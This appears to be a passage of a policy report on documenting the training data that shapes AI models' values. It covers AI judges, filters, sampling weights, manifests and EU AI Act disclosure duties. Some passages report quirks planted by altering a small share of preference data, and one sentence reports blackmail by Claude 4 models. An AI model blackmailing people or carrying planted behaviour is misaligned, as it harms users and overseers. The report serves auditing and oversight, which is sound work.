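|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pseudonym, employer and vendor | Exact model release and host |
| Preparation | Screening, training and pay | Example judgements in the prompt |
| Instructions | Guideline version and answers to questions | Full prompt, with any principles or rubric |
| Verdict | Individual rating before aggregation | Result of every run before combination |
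| Checks | Attention tests and repeated items | Agreement with human labels, and who made them |

The identity of the model matters because models disagree too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the answers. If the same rate held for the invented developer's 40,000 AI-judged comparisons, replacing the judge could change 4,000 to 8,000 verdicts. (Choosing between two answers is a different task, so the real figure could be higher or lower.)

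*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a reward model, lists nine models used as judges in the early stages and seven more in the final one, some of them with web search. The models received the human annotators' guideline, without the sentences about using language models, and up to eight worked examples. This is a good start, but the list does not show which of the 16 models judged a particular row. Each row needs the dated version of its judge, because a name such as "GPT-4o" can cover several releases.

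Zhang and colleagues documented their own AI judges in more detail. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first. When the two verdicts conflicted in their survey, the researchers used the one to which GPT-4o had assigned the higher probability. When this happened in their training experiments, they recorded a tie. The two procedures could therefore produce different labels from the same conflicting verdicts, even though "GPT-4o judged each pair twice" would describe both.

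Because the researchers published the full prompts, readers can also find mistakes in them. One prompt asked GPT-4o which answer showed more "self-expression" values rather than "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. A note in brackets wrongly called the opposite answer "more traditional", a label from a different scale. The prompt for the later experiments uses the correct word. The mistake probably did little harm, since the first judge matched the human labels 88–91% of the time, but readers could not have found it if the researchers had only paraphrased the prompt.

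The later judge scored 78.3% for the same pair of values, on 120 comparisons the researchers had labelled by hand. It had a revised prompt, could call a tie, and compared a different set of answers. The developer therefore has to report the prompt and test data with any accuracy figure, and should also say who supplied the human labels. If the people who wrote the rubric also labelled the test data, high accuracy mainly means that the judge agrees with them.

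Saving the judge's explanations as well may help a reviewer spot a misread instruction. But Oesterling and colleagues caution that neither people nor models reliably report how they reached a decision, so therapy may have influenced a judgment even if the explanation never mentions it.

### How much to reveal about the annotators

Background data about annotators can identify them. Suppose the invented developer publishes the country, gender, age band and education level of its 200 contractors. With five countries, two genders, four age bands and four education levels, there are 160 possible combinations, so each has 1.25 people on average. Anyone who knew a contractor could probably find that person's row and then read their opinions on abortion or religion.

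For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave its annotators an optional, anonymous survey and made clear that their answers would not affect hiring or firing. The survey showed that the annotators were more likely to be white and American. But nobody can link anonymous answers to individual judgements. In the worked example, such a survey might show that some contractors had lost a parent, but not that they were the ones who dissented.

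Kirk and colleagues went much further and published a detailed profile of each participant, linked to that person's ratings by a pseudonym. Participants gave informed consent, the researchers checked the data for personal details, and the terms of use forbid identifying participants. The researchers acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Participants had signed up for a study of how preferences differ between people, which makes the risk easier to justify than for contractors doing routine work.

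An auditor can test several explanations for the therapy habit without demographic data, using only each rater's pseudonym, the vendor and the guideline version. Demographic groups are also a poor guide to how individuals judge answers. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives and Black participants, using a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, and found values of only 0.33 to 0.44.

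An auditor needs the contractors' background data to check whether the developer left out people who would have judged differently. The developer can store this data separately from the ratings and let the auditor link the two on the developer's own computers, taking away only totals for reasonably large groups. Contractors should know about this arrangement before they accept the work.

Annotators' relevant experience may be more useful to record than standard demographics. Díaz and colleagues describe a project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community judged the tweets significantly differently from trained social-work students. For the therapy problem, the developer would learn more by asking whether contractors have been bereaved or have worked in mental health than by asking their ethnicity. Those questions are sensitive too,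 so the developer should ask only contractors who judge such conversations, and let them decline to answer.

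## Recording how the data was generated, filtered and mixed

After comparisons are judged and before training, a developer deletes some, rewrites others and decides how often the model will train on each one. These choices can change what the model learns from the data, even if every judgment stays the same.

### One batch, from raw records to finished dataset

Suppose that 2,000 of the invented assistant's 40,000 AI-judged comparisons are about grief and loneliness, and that these remain from an original 2,600. One model wrote the users' messages, two others answered them, and the AI judge chose the better answer in each pair. In exactly half of the original 2,600, an answer recommending a therapist beat one that did not.

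The developer should save this raw output before changing it, along with the exact release of each model, the prompt it received and the sampling settings, which control how random its wording is. Otherwise nobody can check later whether the judge preferred therapy or the alternatives were just bad. For the Swiss Apertus models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) had 24 models answer each prompt at the same temperature, the main setting for randomness. They kept each model's defaults for the other settings, so anyone who wants to regenerate the answers needs those defaults too.

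Next, a filter removes 400 of the invented comparisons. Its author worried about answers that discuss a death without mentioning professional help, so the filter deletes only comparisons that such an answer won. Deduplication then removes 200 near-identical rows, and in half of them the winning answer suggested therapy.

| Stage | Comparisons | Won by therapy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 2,600 | 1,300 | 50% |
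| After the filter | 2,200 | 1,300 | 59% |
| After deduplication | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

The developer should keep the deleted rows and record why each was removed and which version of the filter removed it. Without the deleted rows, an auditor can see that therapy won 60% of the time but can't tell whether the judge or the filter caused that result.

Some filters explicitly target values. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, publishes the Olmo models with their training data. According to its report *Olmo 3* (2025), one filter removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". That phrase is vague, so readers need the filter's code and some of the examples it removed to know which views Ai2 filtered out.

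Filters can also remove a much larger share of some sources than others. Xu and colleagues removed prompts that were too long or overlapped with their tests, and kept 94.6% overall, but two sources that teach models to follow precise instructions lost 12–19%. Counts for each source before and after each filter would reveal such differences with little effort.

The developer should log which duplicates it removed and how it chose which copy to keep. If two near-identical prompts received opposite verdicts, a rule such as "keep the first" decides arbitrarily which verdict stays in the data. Some repetition is deliberate. Ai2 included certain prompts up to 16 times, with different answers, to give them more weight, and an engineer who later removed the repeated prompts would unknowingly undo that decision.

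If a model then rewrites some of the winning answers, the developer needs to keep both versions, because the judge evaluated only the old one. Xu and colleagues rewrote many answers after finding that an existing safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and a few harmful answers to dangerous ones. They had one model write the new answers and another check them. The original dataset's documentation therefore describes answers that Apertus never learned from.

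### Sampling weights and order

The invented developer wants its assistant to handle sensitive conversations well, so it samples the 2,000 comparisons about grief and loneliness at four times the normal rate. Their share of the training examples is then:

(4 × 2,000) / (4 × 2,000 + 98,000) = 8,000 / 106,000 = 7.5%

A datasheet would list these 2,000 rows as 2% of the data, which is correct for the dataset but not for the training run. Their share of the run can also change even if these rows stay the same. If a later filter removed a quarter of the other 98,000 rows, that share would rise to 9.8%. The developer therefore has to record both the weight and the final number of rows.

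Shares of this size can matter. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers gave a small Olmo model quirks, such as bringing up Italian food, by altering 1.2% to 2.4% of its preference data. They designed the altered pairs to teach one thing, so ordinary comparisons would probably have a weaker effect. Still, an auditor looking for the source of the therapy habit would treat 7.5% as a serious lead and might well ignore 2%.

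Published counts often describe the data available for a training run rather than the data used in it. Xu and colleagues say this explicitly about their audio data. It is also true of the final stage for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, which trains it to follow a published charter of principles. Xu and colleagues list 8,354 prompts for that stage, but the run had 117 steps with a batch size of 64, so it could have used at most 7,488.

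The software that loads the data can also drop examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) discarded every example with an invalid or empty message before training on Dolci-Instruct-SFT, Ai2's published set of demonstrations. This cut the set by nearly 10%, from 2,152,112 examples to 1,944,341.

Many of the missing rows may have been demonstrations of tool use, because a message that only calls a tool often contains no text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 228,000 tool-use examples in the set. If the missing rows were tool-use demonstrations, a routine clean-up removed a whole kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reported that Anthropic blamed a similar gap for most of the blackmail by its Claude 4 models.

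The developer should also record the order of the examples. It normally saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. If the therapy habit is absent at step 400 and present at step 500, the developer can use the order to identify the examples used between those steps, rather than having to consider all 106,000.

### Hashes, versions and the training manifest

A name such as "grief-comparisons-final" is a poor way to identify data, because someone can change the file and keep the name. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's contents, is safer. With SHA-256, a common formula, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Any change to a file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

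Each time the data changes, the developer should save a new version with its own hash and never overwrite the old one. Hashing individual rows as well helps identify which comparisons changed, since a hash of the whole file shows only that something did.

A training manifest puts these pieces together for a single run. For the invented assistant's reward model, it might contain:

| Entry | Contents |
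|---|---|
| Starting model | Hash of the checkpoint |
| Data | Hash and row count of each file (98,000 and 2,000) |
| Weights | 1 for the first file, 4 for the second |
| Examples drawn | 106,000 |
| Order | List of row identifiers in the order used |
| Dropped rows | Identifiers of rows that the loader rejected |
| Software | Versions of the training code and the tokenizer settings |
| Result | Hash of each saved checkpoint |

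The training software should write the manifest itself, since people tend to record what they meant to run rather than what they ran. An auditor can't tell from hashes whether the developer used the listed files, and has to check that in other ways.

Tokenizer settings, which control how software cuts text into tokens, are worth recording because they can affect which models get values training, as they did at Apertus. In early tests, the charter stage made the larger, 70-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics, so the team left the stage out of that model's release. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to tokenizer settings that differed between two runs. Comparing two manifests could have exposed the mismatch in minutes. Both sizes are called Apertus 1.5, but only the 8-billion-parameter model went through the charter stage.

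### Teacher models and earlier versions

The lineage of a dataset links it to the data and models it came from, and should include teacher models, whose answers another model learns from. For the preference pairs behind Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo that reasons before answering, Ai2 took every preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge comparing them. If Qwen3 32B tends to recommend a therapist, that habit is treated as better by default. Describing the data as "200,000 preference comparisons" would wrongly suggest that somebody chose between the answers.

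Developers can also use lineage to identify which datasets to recheck when they find a fault in a teacher model. Some faults are obvious. Xu and colleagues noticed that answers in a multilingual dataset still contained the name of another model, EuroLLM, and had three models, chosen at random, write replacements. But a teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would spot in its text, so developers need to know which model wrote the answers even if they have read them.

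Training data can pass through several datasets before it is used. About 28,000 of the 245,898 Apertus preference pairs use prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Ai2 put those prompts into its own preference dataset with new answers. The Apertus team then kept the prompts but replaced Ai2's answers and judgements with its own. A record that named only Ai2's dataset would imply that Apertus used Ai2's judgements, and would omit the ChatGPT users whose requests determined what the pairs were about.

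Earlier versions of a model can determine what a later one learns. To choose problems for reinforcement learning, Ai2 had a 7-billion-parameter Olmo attempt each one eight times, and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. To save time and computing power, Ai2 then used the filtered set as a starting point for the 32-billion-parameter model. If the larger model's recorded lineage left out the earlier checkpoint, nobody could explain why a particular problem is missing. Some models also come from two earlier checkpoints, as when Ai2 merged two from separate runs.

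### Records of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the stored dataset may contain only prompts, so the developer has to save the model's answers and the grader's scores during training. The developer should also save the grader's version and instructions, as with any AI judge.

The scores determine what each prompt teaches. In Olmo 3's method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each one gets:

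advantage = score − average score of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the invented assistant writes eight answers to a widower, and the grader gives 0.9 to the three that mention a therapist and 0.5 to the other five. Subtracting the average score of 0.65 gives the therapy answers an advantage of +0.25 and the others −0.15. If all eight mention a therapist and score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model at that step. Olmo's software discards such groups. A list of prompts therefore can't show which ones affected the model.

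The length of the training run also matters. Ai2 first trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps on the same dataset and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's score on Ai2's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although documentation of the dataset would be identical for both versions.

A change of grader can be just as easy to miss. A large Qwen model scored each answer in the published Apertus preference pairs for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. In a later stage, which trained Apertus on its own newly generated answers, a smaller Qwen model scored only helpfulness. Xu and colleagues had found that the four scores mostly rose and fell together, so the change may have made little difference. But the 8-billion-parameter model went through only the later stage, and someone who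 inspected the published pairs would wrongly conclude that its grader had scored honesty separately.

If the grader is a reward model, it needs its own manifest. The developer should also log the step at which it switches reward models. If the therapy habit appears soon afterwards, the comparisons used to train the new reward model are the obvious place to look.

Storage space is a weak reason not to save the answers, at least when they are short. The smaller Apertus model wrote 12 answers to each of 242,688 prompts in that later stage, or about 2.9 million in total. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, the text would take about 24 gigabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on a memory stick. Models that reason at length need more space; Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer.

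Rerunning the training would not reproduce the original answers, because the model samples its words at random. Ai2's system also updates the model while it is generating an answer, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions of the model.

### Machine-readable standards

Software can't reliably search thousands of datasheets written in prose. Several standards put the same information in fixed fields, but their designers intended them for different uses.

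*Croissant* (2024) describes a format that helps people find datasets and load them into training software. It covers a dataset's name, version, files and internal structure, and can record snapshots of data that keeps changing. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends the format to cover responsible-AI documentation. Croissant suits preference data quite well if the developer includes columns for the judge and the guideline version, because it can define those columns in a form software can read. But it doesn't record what a developer did with the dataset in a particular training run.

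SPDX (2024) grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a software product. Version 3 also covers AI models and datasets. Its dataset profile has fields for size, collection method and preprocessing. Its build profile records a software build's settings, its start and end times, and a hash of its configuration. A developer could treat a training run as a build and list the fourfold weight among its settings, but that setting has no agreed name, so another company's software probably wouldn't recognise it. A draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 includes the same profiles.

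The Data & Trust Alliance (2023), a consortium of businesses, proposed eight standards covering source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. The standards body OASIS took over the work in 2025 and published a draft for comment in May 2026. The standards are useful for deciding whether a company may use a dataset it has bought. OASIS's *Call for Participation* promises labels "down to database, table, and column levels". But in the invented dataset, one column holds the verdicts of both 200 contractors and an AI judge, so its label would have to read "mixed" unless the developer split the data into separate tables.

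| Question about the therapy habit | Croissant | SPDX 3 | Data & Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of the data is this? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by identifier and date |
| Who judged this comparison? | If the data has a column for it | Only in a general description | Only if each judge has a separate table |
| Which teacher wrote the answers? | If the data has a column for it | Through links between models and data | Through generation method and lineage |
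| How often did training sample it? | No standard field | Possibly, as a build setting | No standard field |

A sensible arrangement is to use Croissant to describe the dataset and SPDX to record its links to models, with both pointing to the developer's own manifest by its hash. The Data & Trust Alliance fields are worth adding when data passes between companies.

### What outsiders can reconstruct from open releases

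Ai2 and the Apertus project have published the fullest examples. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the demonstrations, the individual preferred and rejected answers, the prompts for reinforcement learning, the training code, and checkpoints from each stage. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Goodfire, identifies answer pairs in this data that rewarded compliance with dangerous requests. A summary that said only "safety data" would not have revealed those pairs.

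Other teams have repeated the training itself. *Alignment Pretraining* describes repeating the demonstration and preference stages but not reinforcement learning. It reports 150,000 preference pairs, while *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports 259,922 in the published dataset. The first team may have used a subset, but a reader can't tell which pairs it used without a manifest.

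*WildTrace* (2026) ran all three stages and logged every reinforcement-learning prompt that produced a non-zero advantage. Developers should keep this sort of record, but this one covers only the *WildTrace* run. Because answers are sampled randomly, different prompts may have mattered when Ai2 trained the original model.

The Apertus project released its mix of 3.7 million text demonstrations, the answers from all 24 models with their scores, the resulting preference pairs, and a checkpoint after each stage. Its report includes the full instructions given to the model that judged the answers. That judge was one of the 24 models and supplied 21.6% of the winning answers, more than any other, so it may have favoured its own writing. Xu and colleagues could not rule this out, but outsiders can use the released material to test it by giving the same answers to a different judge and seeing how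 many of the winners change.

Checkpoints are useful even without the answers generated during reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) used them to track how Olmo and Apertus models changed from one training stage to the next. An outsider could use them the same way to find the stage at which a model starts recommending therapists. Tracing that behavior to specific training data would be harder for the smaller Apertus model, because the project's list of released datasets does not include the 2.9 million answers the model wrote during preference training.

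Newer kinds of training require more documentation. On 1 December 2026, Ai2 released a research assistant it had trained entirely in simulated search environments, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the model, code and data. What such a model learns depends partly on what the simulated search engine returns, so the record should include the environment's version and responses as well as the prompts and grades.

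## What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes three duties concerning training data. Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that build AI systems for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, have to meet standards for the data itself. Each duty covers some of the data that shapes a model's values, though none is specifically about values.

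### Documentation for the authorities

Under Article 53(1)(a), a developer has to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, how many data points it contains, and how the developer looks for biases. The developer also has to explain its main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for".

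A thorough answer for the invented assistant would give an investigator a very good start, since it would mention the contractors, the AI judge, the filter that favoured therapy answers, and the extra weight on conversations about grief. But Annex XI doesn't mention judges, their instructions or preference comparisons, so a developer could probably comply with a few general paragraphs. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones, must also describe their alignment and fine-tuning.

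The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard documentation form that goes a little further. Developers use it to describe how they annotated their data, which models generated their synthetic data, and how and why they made the key decisions in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release, which should help auditors who examine the model long after the contractors have left.

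The authorities have to keep this documentation confidential, so the public can't read it. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write it unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they still have to publish the training data summary.

### Data standards for high-risk systems

Article 10 is stricter because it sets standards for the data itself. A company that builds a high-risk system must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also manage how people label the data, look for biases and gaps, and state what it assumes the data measures.

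That last requirement would be very useful for preference data. For example, a company that trains a hiring tool on recruiters' choices between applicants would have to decide whether those choices measure how well people would do the job or only whom the recruiters liked.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Talking to bereaved people doesn't in itself make the invented assistant high-risk, so Article 10 would not apply to its therapy habit. If another company turned the assistant into a tool for shortlisting job applicants, that company would take on the Article 10 duties and would probably need information from the original developer to meet them.

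No company has to meet these standards yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 it adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

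### The template for the public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on, using the European Commission's template. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes preference comparisons and demonstrations.

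The Commission designed the template mainly for people with legal rights over the data, such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their books. It also hoped to help people protect their personal data, companies check how diverse a model's training data is, and researchers study a model's limitations and risks. The stated aims do not include explaining who decided what a model should value.

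The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Developers therefore don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If the invented developer's 100,000 comparisons average 1,000 tokens each, they total 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of 10 trillion. The developer could double that data or delete it all and almost certainly tick the same box.

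Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, had asked for exact figures on the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges. Exact token counts would not have revealed much about a model's values, since a small amount of preference data can change its behaviour. A breakdown by source would have been more useful, because it could show, for example, that an AI judge decided 40% of the comparisons.

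The template puts value-shaping data in several different places, depending on how the developer got it:

| Part of the invented case, or a variation on it | Section | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 comparisons judged by contractors | 2.6 | A narrative description |
| 40,000 comparisons judged by a model | 2.5 | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise some information about it |
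| Comparisons bought ready-made from a data company | 2.2.2 | Usually a general description |
| Comparisons anyone can download for free | 2.1 | The dataset's name if it is "large", otherwise a general description |
| Users' clicks on feedback buttons | 2.4 | Which of the developer's products they came from |
| The filter that deleted 400 comparisons | None | Nothing |
| The fourfold weight on grief and loneliness | None | Nothing |
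| The contractors' instructions | None | Nothing |

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, and its instructions mention AI feedback. A developer that uses another company's model as a judge has to name that model and link to its summary, if there is one. In principle, a reader could follow these links to reconstruct part of a model's lineage.

However, developers don't have to report models that only clean or enrich data. An AI judge counts as a source of synthetic data, but a model that filters the judge's verdicts apparently does not, even if the filter affects what the assistant learns as much as the judge does. The template's section on removing illegal content excludes other ways of selecting data, such as filtering out particular political opinions.

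Human judgements go in section 2.6, which covers "other sources of data", including digitised books and paper records. Its instructions list "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" as an example and require only a narrative description. The developer could truthfully describe the 60,000 human judgements as "Contractors compared answers written by our models", and wouldn't have to say how many contractors there were, who employed them, or what it told them to prefer.

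Public preference datasets can also go unnamed, because developers have to name only "large" public datasets. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the developer used. Anthropic's early dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons is tiny next to a crawl of the web, so a developer that trained on both would have to name only the crawl.

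Developers have to update a summary when further training makes it out of date, normally every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Replacing one commercial AI judge with another would change an answer in section 2.5. Rewriting the contractors' instructions could change the assistant more, but it wouldn't require an update, because the summary doesn't include them.

### What three developers wrote

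OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. It adds that "specialized internal and third-party models" may have generated examples for purposes including instruction following, reasoning and safety, but doesn't name them. A reader can't tell whether any of these models judged answers as well as writing them.

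OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used (Luna, Terra or Sol). It also leaves out the links to the models' summaries.

Under "other sources", OpenAI writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve its models on many tasks. Its only example is data about real-world knowledge work, made with experienced professionals. This confirms that people outside the company helped make the training data, but the entry doesn't mention preference comparisons or give enough detail to find out whose judgement the model learned from.

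Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is vaguer about synthetic data. The template requires the names of models, but Anthropic lists types of model: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

The only "other source" Anthropic mentions is "acquired physical texts", presumably books. Earlier in the summary, in a general description of the text and images, Anthropic acknowledges using preference data but doesn't say where it came from. Anthropic may have counted human judgements as private datasets from other companies, or AI may have produced all the judgements, since Claude ranks answers for its own training.

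The summary for Apertus 1.5 contains the least about these two kinds of data. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the project ticked "Yes" for synthetic data, without details, and "No" for other sources. The "No" could well be right, since an AI model scored the answers in the published preference pairs.

The Apertus project has released its preference pairs and the judge's instructions, yet anyone who compared only these fields would conclude that it was more secretive than OpenAI. The summary links to some of the project's datasets and code, but readers must look through them to find out what "Yes" means.

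The companies also differ on user feedback, which can shape a model's values because a thumbs-up is a judgement of an answer. Anthropic says it may train on conversations when users report feedback or otherwise allow it, and on data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with the model itself but "Yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. It probably ticked "No" because GPT-6 Astra had not been released when OpenAI collected the data. Neither company reveals how much of this feedback it used.

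### Grades for the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade the summaries using 242 metrics. An evaluator scores each metric 0, 0.5 or 1, and the more important ones carry more weight. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score reflects how easily people can access and understand it.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to assess. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for the first Apertus models had the highest transparency score, 92.9%, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 had the lowest, 33.3%. Microsoft answered the Phi-4 document's question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

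The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, which had not labelled the document as a public summary. Microsoft also released Phi-4 before August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The low score is good evidence that the document is uninformative, but it is not good evidence that Microsoft broke the law.

A summary can also score highly without explaining where a model's values came from. Only 28 of the 242 metrics concern synthetic data and other sources. The evaluator mostly checks whether the description of human judgements is relevant, accurate and readable. No metric covers what the judges were told or how the developer chose them.

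A single ticked box can also greatly affect a score. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the method's designers work, gave the newer Apertus summary only 54.2% for transparency. The score was low mainly because the project had ticked "Yes" for web crawlers without describing them.

The project had done the same for synthetic data, yet it scored 100% in that section. This looks like a mistake, because the method requires answers to the follow-up questions after a "Yes". By December the lab had raised the overall transparency grade from C to B+.

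Accuracy is even harder to grade. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section on synthetic and other data 26% for clarity, 31% for completeness and 100% for correctness. The evaluators had no access to the training data, so the correctness score can only mean that they found nothing wrong.

Many more summaries have appeared since January. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had still published none. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). In early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

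The grades for some well-known models were:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

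Enforcement began on 2 August, so the prospect of fines probably explains part of the increase. But companies also kept releasing models that needed summaries, which is partly why the number of missing summaries grew too.

Some of those 46 models may not need their own summary. Developers can use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, as long as they list the models it covers. For example, AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol, and accepts that Sol might not need one if it is based on Luna. An outsider can't tell whether Sol needs its own summary without knowing how the two models are related.

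### Complaints and replies

AI Accountability Lab's complaints in August were mostly about copyright and personal data. Developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but didn't specify which version. None listed the individual websites it had crawled, although the template requires large companies to list the top 10% by amount of content. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

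The lab concluded that most developers were filling in the template superficially to avoid real compliance. That criticism is reasonable where developers left out websites that the template explicitly requires, but it is harder to justify for human feedback, where one vague sentence is arguably enough to comply.

The companies have said little in their own defence. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January news report in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. The researchers also contacted the four developers that had published labelled summaries. By the time they wrote, only the Apertus project had responded, accepting the criticisms and promising to take them into account in its next summary.

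Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that the big developers were waiting for someone else to publish a summary first, and that they were reluctant to admit they all train on more or less the same public web data. It argues that, because of this overlap, full summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets.

This argument is plausible for pre-training but much weaker for value-shaping data. Developers write their own demonstrations, choose their own judges and decide what those judges should reward, so a detailed account could help a competitor copy them. But an outsider would need the same account to understand the model's values. The Commission could have required some details that reveal very little to competitors, such as the number of human judges and whether they followed a written policy.

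It is also unclear whether anyone can use the summaries. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosures effective, and they compare the resulting disclosures to nutrition labels. The European summary is particularly hard to make useful because the same few pages are meant to help novelists, privacy campaigners, researchers and companies choosing a model.

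### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

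Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could face a fine that is very large for its size.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

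More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

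A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and can be fined if it still doesn't reply. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The questions made public so far are about copyright, security and safety, not who judges the models' answers. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but a correct description of human feedback can be very short. To investigate the therapy habit, the office would do better to demand the technical documentation and then ask for the contractors' guidelines and the filter's logs.

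Article 91 lets the Commission request further information only when it needs that information to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act, and recommending therapists too often is not in itself a breach. The AI Office might have a stronger case for a request if the documentation said that the developer had checked its preference data for biases, and the assistant's behaviour suggested otherwise. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, so a developer that invented an explanation afterwards would risk a fine.

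Martino Lena thinks regulators need to see both a company's documents and the decisions behind them, such as what the company means by "safe" and when it decides to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without forcing every company to make the same ones. Annex XI already requires developers to explain their main design choices, but they decide which ones count as main, and only the authorities see the explanation.

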